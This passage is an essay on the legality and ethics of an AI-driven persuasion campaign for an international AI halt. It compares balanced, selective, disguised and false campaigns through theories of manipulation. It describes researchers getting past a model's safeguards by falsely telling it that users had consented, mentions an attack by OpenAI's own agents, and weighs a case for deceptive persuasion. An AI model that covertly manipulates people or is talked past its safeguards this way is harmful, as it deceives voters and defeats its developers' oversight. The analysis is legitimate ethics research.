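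A second duty requires publishers to disclose that an AI wrote a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign could therefore publish thousands of AI-drafted articles and comments under its own name without mentioning AI, as long as its staff checked them first. The Zurich researchers also reviewed their comments, but nobody publicly took responsibility for them, so a campaign run in the same way could not easily use this exception.

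American law gives campaigners much more freedom. The First Amendment protects political speech particularly strongly, including some that is anonymous or false. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim military honours. Fraud and defamation remain illegal, but an invented life story in an argument about AI policy would often be neither. Courts have not settled how far these protections extend to text that a machine writes with little human involvement.

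Some states restrict undisclosed bots. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about whether it is human in order to influence their vote in an election. The law would probably not cover a campaign that asked people to write to Congress about a treaty.

The First Amendment limits only governments. Reddit could ban the Zurich accounts without showing that they had broken any law, and an AI company can refuse to serve a campaign it dislikes. In the United States, the policies of platforms and AI companies would probably restrict a halt campaign more than legislation would.

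### The developers' own rules

Since dropping persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, OpenAI has relied on its terms of use, which limit political campaigning and lobbying. Jaidka and Ahmed add that OpenAI's usage policies of January 2025 restricted disinformation and false online engagement, and required customers to tell people when they were dealing with an automated system. The Reddit experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o among other models, conflicted with these rules. A campaign conducted openly would comply with the rules on deception but might still break the limits on political campaigning and lobbying.

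Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its most advanced models. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The rule covers what a model could do and which safeguards it needs, so it doesn't forbid any particular campaign. But an AI persuasive enough to bring about a halt by itself could almost certainly cause that kind of harm if someone misused it. Google DeepMind would then have to restrict access to the ability the campaign needed.

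Some of Anthropic's rules are addressed to the AI itself. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, and uses in training, describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Under it, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and treat political questions even-handedly by default. The constitution also includes a test that the Reddit accounts would have failed: if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

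The constitution still leaves room for an open campaign. Writing a persuasive essay at someone's request does not count as dishonesty, and companies that build products on Claude can ask it to argue for one side. Claude is supposed to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. A campaign that persuaded voters openly and left the decision to parliaments would not obviously break that rule, but a secret one would be much harder to defend.

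A developer could therefore run an open campaign for a halt without breaking the main principles in these documents. OpenAI would have to make an exception to its restrictions on political use, but it wrote those restrictions for its customers and can change them. A concealed campaign would conflict with OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on deception. But those rules are mostly voluntary promises, and a company convinced that everyone was about to die might break them.

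Outsiders could get around the rules more easily. The Zurich team used a model to profile Reddit users and told it that the users had given informed consent and that it need not "worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". The users had not given informed consent, and the model had no way to check. The team also used Llama 3.1, which Meta lets anyone download. Someone who runs such a model on their own computers can ignore its developer's terms, and the developer cannot see what it writes or cut off access.

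## Four versions of a halt campaign, judged ethically

A halt campaign could stay within the law and still wrong the people it persuaded. Whether it did would depend largely on its methods. Suppose an organisation sincerely believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. It has an AI that persuades better than human experts, and it wants voters to support an enforced international halt. It could run the campaign in four ways:

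- In a balanced campaign, the AI says that it is an AI, who runs it and what it wants. It gives the best arguments on both sides and describes the costs of a halt, including the inspections and the limits on research.
- In a selective campaign, the AI is just as open about itself and says only true things. But it leaves out whatever would weaken its case, and picks the arguments most likely to move each listener.
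- In a disguised campaign, what the AI says about the danger is true, but it poses as an ordinary citizen or hides the organisation behind it.
- In a false campaign, the AI makes claims that its operators know to be untrue, or the operators stage evidence, such as a fake AI attack.

Two polls from autumn 2026 show how a selective campaign could mislead. The AI could truthfully tell a voter that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, without mentioning that only 33 per cent called the risk of extinction high. The voter would believe nothing false about either poll but would still get the wrong idea of what other people think.

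### What counts as manipulation

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree on how to define it. Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most proposed definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. It treats the view that manipulation is hidden influence as a version of the first.

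Taken literally, bypassing reason means changing what people do without engaging their thinking at all, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. None of the four campaigns does this, because even a lie gives the listener something to reason about. Looser definitions cover more kinds of influence. Moti Gorin calls influence manipulative if it deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons, and can do so even when they get someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. On his view, a selective campaign could manipulate a voter even if a halt was necessary, for instance by winning her over with a worry about electricity bills that the organisers thought irrelevant.

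Trickery accounts concern the faulty states of mind that influence can produce, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or too much attention to something minor. A false campaign clearly tricks people, and a disguised campaign tricks them about who is talking. A selective campaign may give them a distorted picture using only true statements. The political theorist Keith Dowding would rule out any appeal to reasons the persuader does not accept. By his standard, campaigners who fear extinction may talk about job losses only if they think job losses are also a good reason for a halt.

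Appeals to fear are harder to judge. In the 1964 American presidential election, the "Daisy" advertisement showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. Noggle (2021) observes in *Manipulation in Politics* that people often treat it as a model case of political manipulation, although nothing about its appeal to fear is deceptive. On a trickery account, a frightening message is manipulative if the fear is out of proportion to the danger, but people disagree about how large the danger from AI is. Some philosophers judge proportion by what the speaker believes, which would allow a campaigner who sincerely expects everyone to die to say so in frightening terms. Others judge it by the facts, in which case nobody can tell whether the message is manipulative without first knowing how dangerous AI is.

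Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation in *Online Manipulation* (2019) as hidden influence on someone's decisions, and they think it can consist entirely of true information. In one of their examples, a person who loves martinis but worries about gaining weight plans an evening of drinking. Friends secretly agree to share articles about the calories in alcohol, and after seeing the articles, the person decides not to drink. Although the person had already agreed that drinking was a bad idea, Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation because the friends secretly steered a decision the person believed was their own. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the same authors argue that online manipulation can cost people money, but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy.

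A disguised campaign would work much as the friends did. Another example from *Online Manipulation* shows why a hidden sponsor matters. Smokers who see a graphic health warning on a cigarette packet can guess roughly who put it there and why. If they later learned that the alcohol industry had paid officials to require the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, they would rightly feel manipulated, even though smoking is as harmful as the warnings claim. Voters could fairly feel the same if they learned that an AI developer had secretly paid for a halt campaign because it was falling behind its rivals.

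Susser and colleagues worry more about hidden influence when it exploits a weakness and targets a particular person. This counts against tailoring arguments to each listener, unless the AI explains what it knows about them and how it used that knowledge. Organisers could give up tailoring without losing much persuasive power, since it added little in the British experiments.

Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure seem manipulative even though people usually notice them, which is why some philosophers count certain kinds of pressure as manipulation. An AI that contacted the same people every month until they agreed would be nagging them, even if each conversation was honest. So even a balanced campaign should stop contacting anyone who asks it to.

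An AI may also manipulate people without anyone intending it. If operators train a system only on how far it shifts opinion, it may learn to flatter people or to alarm them needlessly. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, because they think manipulation requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden. Michael Klenk's account seems more useful here. He thinks manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. On that view, a balanced campaign could become manipulative through neglect if its operators measured how persuasive the AI was but never checked how it persuaded.

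### The publicity test

In her 1978 book *Lying*, the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a test that does not depend on any definition of manipulation. Someone considering a lie should ask whether they could defend it publicly to reasonable people, including those they mean to deceive. Asking friends and colleagues is not enough, because they tend to share the liar's aims and blind spots. The public defence usually has to be imaginary, since a lie announced in advance would not work. But people do openly approve some forms of deception beforehand, such as the use of unmarked police cars.

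A balanced campaign is clearly ethically acceptable. Much of a selective campaign is acceptable too, because voters expect advocates to argue for their own side, as lawyers and charities do. But reasonable people would object to an omission that misled them about what they were voting for. A campaign that described the danger but never mentioned foreign inspectors, or restrictions that might last for decades, would seek support under false pretences. Noggle's examples of political manipulation include a candidate who conceals his support for a policy that most voters oppose.

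A disguised campaign fails the test. Its operators could not show that they needed the disguise, since disclosing the use of AI made little difference to persuasion in experiments. They might answer that an invented life story persuades better than messages openly written by AI, but the anger at the Zurich researchers on Reddit suggests that the public would receive that defence badly.

A false campaign would normally fail Bok's test as well. Its organisers would say that the situation is not normal, and that reasonable people would want to be lied to if it kept them alive. Bok's test alone cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about what a reasonable person should believe about AI. But the organisers would still have to defend their deception as a general policy. The public would then have to accept lies from every group that sincerely feared a catastrophe, and such groups have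 been badly wrong before, as they were about overpopulation.

| Campaign | Undermines reason | Trickery | Hidden influence | Publicity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | No, if operators check its methods | No, if its claims are accurate | No | Passes |
| Selective | Sometimes, if it picks arguments only for their effect | Yes, if omissions leave a false picture | Yes, if listeners do not know about the tailoring | Passes only if it states the costs of a halt |
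| Disguised | Yes, because listeners cannot take the source into account | Yes, about who is speaking | Yes | Fails |
| False | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails, unless an emergency excuses it |

### When the persuader far outmatches the listener

A persuader can steer people with true statements. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate. The risk is the same, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose surgery when they hear the survival rate. An AI makes many choices of wording like this in every conversation, and a very capable one could predict their effects far better than a surgeon can.

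Noggle argues that a deliberate choice of wording can be objectionable even though every speaker has to choose some wording. In Noggle's comparison, passengers on a crowded train cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

Superior skill is not wrong in itself. Patients rely on doctors who know far more than they do, and jurors listen to barristers who argue far better. But a doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest, and the patient can get a second opinion. A barrister faces an opponent of similar skill in front of a judge. An AI that argued privately with a voter, for its owner's purposes, would have no such checks. A fair campaign would have to provide them, for instance by giving people its sources and time to think, and by offering a conversation with an equally capable AI that opposes a halt.

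Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't take away much of a person's autonomy, since manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation, including some in courtship, is harmless or even valuable. Her view is fairly reassuring about current AI, which failed to win over more than half of the people who initially opposed its position, but it would be much less reassuring about an AI that hardly anyone could refuse.

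Near-irresistible persuasion would also defeat the safeguards, because an AI that could convince almost anyone could persuade people not to bother with a second opinion. Susser and colleagues argue that someone subject to open influence either can resist it, and so makes their own choice, or cannot, and so is coerced. Someone whom an irresistible AI had talked into supporting a halt would fit neither description. They would have had no real choice but would sincerely believe that they had weighed the arguments, whereas a person with a gun to their head knows what is happening and can say afterwards that they had no choice. The truth of the AI's arguments would be little reassurance if it could have found equally true ones for the opposite conclusion.

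### The emergency defence

Most philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified. Noggle imagines an FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. The best defence of a deceptive halt campaign is similarly that a lie is a lesser evil than extinction, which would kill the people the lie was meant to save.

The case for the lie seems overwhelming when judged by expected lives saved. If deception reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, even without counting future generations. Respecting voters' judgement also does them little good if they all die.

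Michael Walzer described an exception of this kind in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He holds that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and exceptionally horrifying. Walzer thought Britain faced such an emergency early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had few ways of fighting back except bombing German cities. He thought leaders who order such attacks still bear guilt for them, even in an emergency.

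Deceiving people is far less serious than bombing them, so a lower standard seems fair. But voters have a right to decide what their country does about AI, while the terrorist has no right to keep the bomb's location secret. The interrogator also knows that there is a bomb, but the campaigners cannot be as certain of the danger from AI. A deceptive campaign should therefore have to meet at least four conditions: a well-founded belief in the danger, no honest alternative, a good chance of success, and firm limits on how the persuasive AI is used afterwards.

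Sincere and well-informed people can be wrong about an emergency. In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could lead to an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, report that he later decided he had overestimated the German threat. Even among people who take the danger from AI seriously, estimates of it range from below 25 per cent to above 95 per cent. Someone who acts on the highest estimates acts on a belief that many informed people reject, and if the campaign is secret, those people have no chance to correct it.

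The organisers also still have honest alternatives. Nobody has tried a national campaign for a halt with an AI that argues openly, and most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. The organisers could reply that honest argument has so far produced only voluntary promises, and that it might be too late by the time every honest method had failed. This is a serious reply, but it justifies lying only if lies would succeed where honest argument had failed. The evidence suggests they would not, since one AI model became no more convincing when researchers told it to make things up.

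Staged evidence might be more effective than false claims, because OpenAI changed its plans within weeks of discovering a real attack by its own agents. But outside investigators examined that attack in detail, and they would probably examine a staged one just as closely.

The chance of success is also low. Earlier estimates put the lasting effect of a text message campaign at hundredths of a point, and a deceptive campaign would have to stay secret as well. If the chance of exposure were 5 per cent each year, the organisers would have about a 36 per cent chance of keeping the secret for 20 years.

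A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose an honest campaign would raise the chance of a lasting halt by 2 percentage points. A deceptive one would raise it by 3 points if it stayed secret but lower it by 5 if the truth came out. If e is the chance of exposure, deception does better only if:

3(1 − e) − 5e > 2

This requires e to be below 12.5 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure each year, the total risk would pass that limit in the third year. These figures are invented, but deception would have to be much more effective than honesty to make up for a substantial risk of exposure.

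Walzer's example shows why the system's later use would need limits. Britain kept bombing German cities long after the danger of defeat had passed, and most of the civilians killed in the bombing died in that later period. The owners of a deceptive AI would be similarly tempted to keep using it. A halt might have to survive decades of elections, so they could always claim that the emergency was continuing. Even if they promised to delete the system, the public could not enforce that promise without knowing the system existed.

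A deceptive campaign for a halt does not meet these conditions today. The defence could still succeed in an extreme case, where the danger was nearly certain, honest persuasion had failed and one lie would be enough. Even then, on a common view that Noggle describes, there would still be something wrong with the deception, although stronger reasons outweighed it. Susser and colleagues similarly say that even justified manipulation does real harm, which people have to weigh against its benefits. The organisers would owe the public the truth as soon as it was safe to tell it.

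### Consent and trust

If voters supported a halt because of a deceptive campaign, the resulting law might be legally valid, but it would hardly have their consent. Noggle writes that manipulation seems to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends. Medical ethicists similarly hold, for the most part, that a patient's consent is not valid if a doctor obtained it by manipulation. Susser and colleagues add that people may tolerate some interference with what they buy, but probably want much less of it in politics.

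Most people want AI companies to slow down, but in the September 2026 poll only 30 per cent chose even a temporary stop. A deceptive campaign would therefore make a real wish for caution look like support for something much stricter. The organisers could object that the companies are risking everyone's lives without having asked for the public's consent, and that the campaign would only help the public get what it already wants. The poll doesn't support the second claim, and if the companies were wrong not to ask for consent, the campaigners should ask for it honestly.

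Foreign governments would have their own reasons to be angry. If the Chinese government discovered that an American AI had secretly manipulated its officials into signing a treaty, it could reasonably treat this as a hostile act and withdraw. Suspicion might do damage even before a campaign began, as Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*.

Exposure would also make a halt harder to enforce. Engineers who lost their work and companies that lost their investments would be less likely to obey a law won by deception than one they had opposed in a fair debate. Inspectors who found a hidden data centre would need governments to believe their evidence, but a government once fooled by staged evidence would have good reason to doubt them. The public might also ignore a later warning that was true.

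### The unilateralist's curse

Several groups might be able to run a deceptive campaign, and one would be enough to do the damage. Bostrom and colleagues call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that the campaign would in fact do more harm than good. Each group wants to act only if this would benefit everyone, but any of them may misjudge the effects. If there are N groups, and each independently has a chance p of wrongly judging the campaign good, the chance that at least one acts is:

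1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five groups each have a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41 per cent. With 20 groups, it would be 88 per cent.

Even if none of the five groups is selfish or biased towards acting, and most of them judge the campaign correctly, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. To bring the overall risk back down to 10 per cent, each group would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 2 per cent.

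The groups' errors would not be independent, because people who worry about AI read many of the same essays and often know each other. If all five groups relied on exactly the same reasoning, the chance that any of them acted would be only 10 per cent, but if one acted, all of them would.

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each group should be less willing to act alone. The groups can share their evidence and try to agree. Groups that cannot communicate can each ask whether the campaign would still seem worthwhile if every other group had judged it more harshly. In one version of the model, four groups do best if each acts only when it estimates the benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero.

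The groups can also vote. A harmful campaign would then go ahead only if at least three of the five were wrong. The chance of that would be less than 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but a vote would not help if they all shared the same mistaken reasoning.

Bostrom and colleagues see a problem with letting only those able to act take part in the decision. Some groups may have chosen not to develop the ability because they thought using it would be a bad idea, so leaving them out would skew the result. There is also a moral case for including everyone the decision would affect, which for a halt means the public in every country.

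A balanced campaign largely avoids the unilateralist's curse because it leaves the decision to voters who have heard both sides. If the organisers have misjudged the danger, those voters can reject the halt. A false campaign weakens this safeguard because it misleads the voters who could have caught the mistake.

The argument also applies to AI developers. If five companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a catastrophic system was safe to build, the chance that at least one would build it would also be 41 per cent. An international halt would address this by making the decision collective. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that one party can also block a plan that needs everyone's agreement, such as a treaty that all signatories must ratify. A single overconfident government could prevent a halt in this way.

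Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasises this admission. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most others with access to them presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. But Ellsberg gave the public genuine documents and let people draw their own conclusions. His example could justify an employee who leaked real evidence of danger from an AI company, but it does not justify faking such evidence.

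### Methods that favour the truth

A group that shows how well deception works also helps everyone else who wants to deceive. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes a related, more general distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A symmetric weapon, such as violence, serves any side equally well. He calls logical debate asymmetric because it works better for people who are in the right. In the passage that LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* quotes, he limits this claim to ideal conditions and concedes that these may never occur.

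Fake identities and staged evidence would work as well for AI companies as for a halt campaign. The companies could use them to convince the public that AI is safe, and could afford to do so on a much larger scale.

Even when AI persuasion relies on arguments, it can work for either side, whether or not that side is right. In the American election experiment it moved voters in both directions, and in the British experiments inaccurate claims accompanied persuasion about as often as accurate ones. Finding an AI convincing may therefore be poor evidence that it is right.

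One way to measure this is to divide the chance that the AI convinces someone of a true conclusion by the chance that it convinces them of a false one. If it succeeds half the time in both cases, the ratio is 1, and the fact that it convinced someone is no evidence that its conclusion is true. If it succeeds 60 per cent of the time with true conclusions and 20 per cent with false ones, the ratio is 3. Someone who initially gave the conclusion a 50 per cent chance of being true could reasonably raise that to 75 per cent after finding the AI convincing.

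Organisers could try to raise the ratio with the safeguards a fair campaign needs anyway, which should make false conclusions harder to defend than true ones. These safeguards would also benefit the organisers, because if AI is less dangerous than they believe, an honest debate might show them their mistake before they cause a harmful halt.

But a balanced campaign could lose even if a halt is necessary, because many listeners will not check sources and the benefits of AI are easier to see than the danger. Anyone who runs a campaign that gives the other side a fair hearing has to accept that risk.
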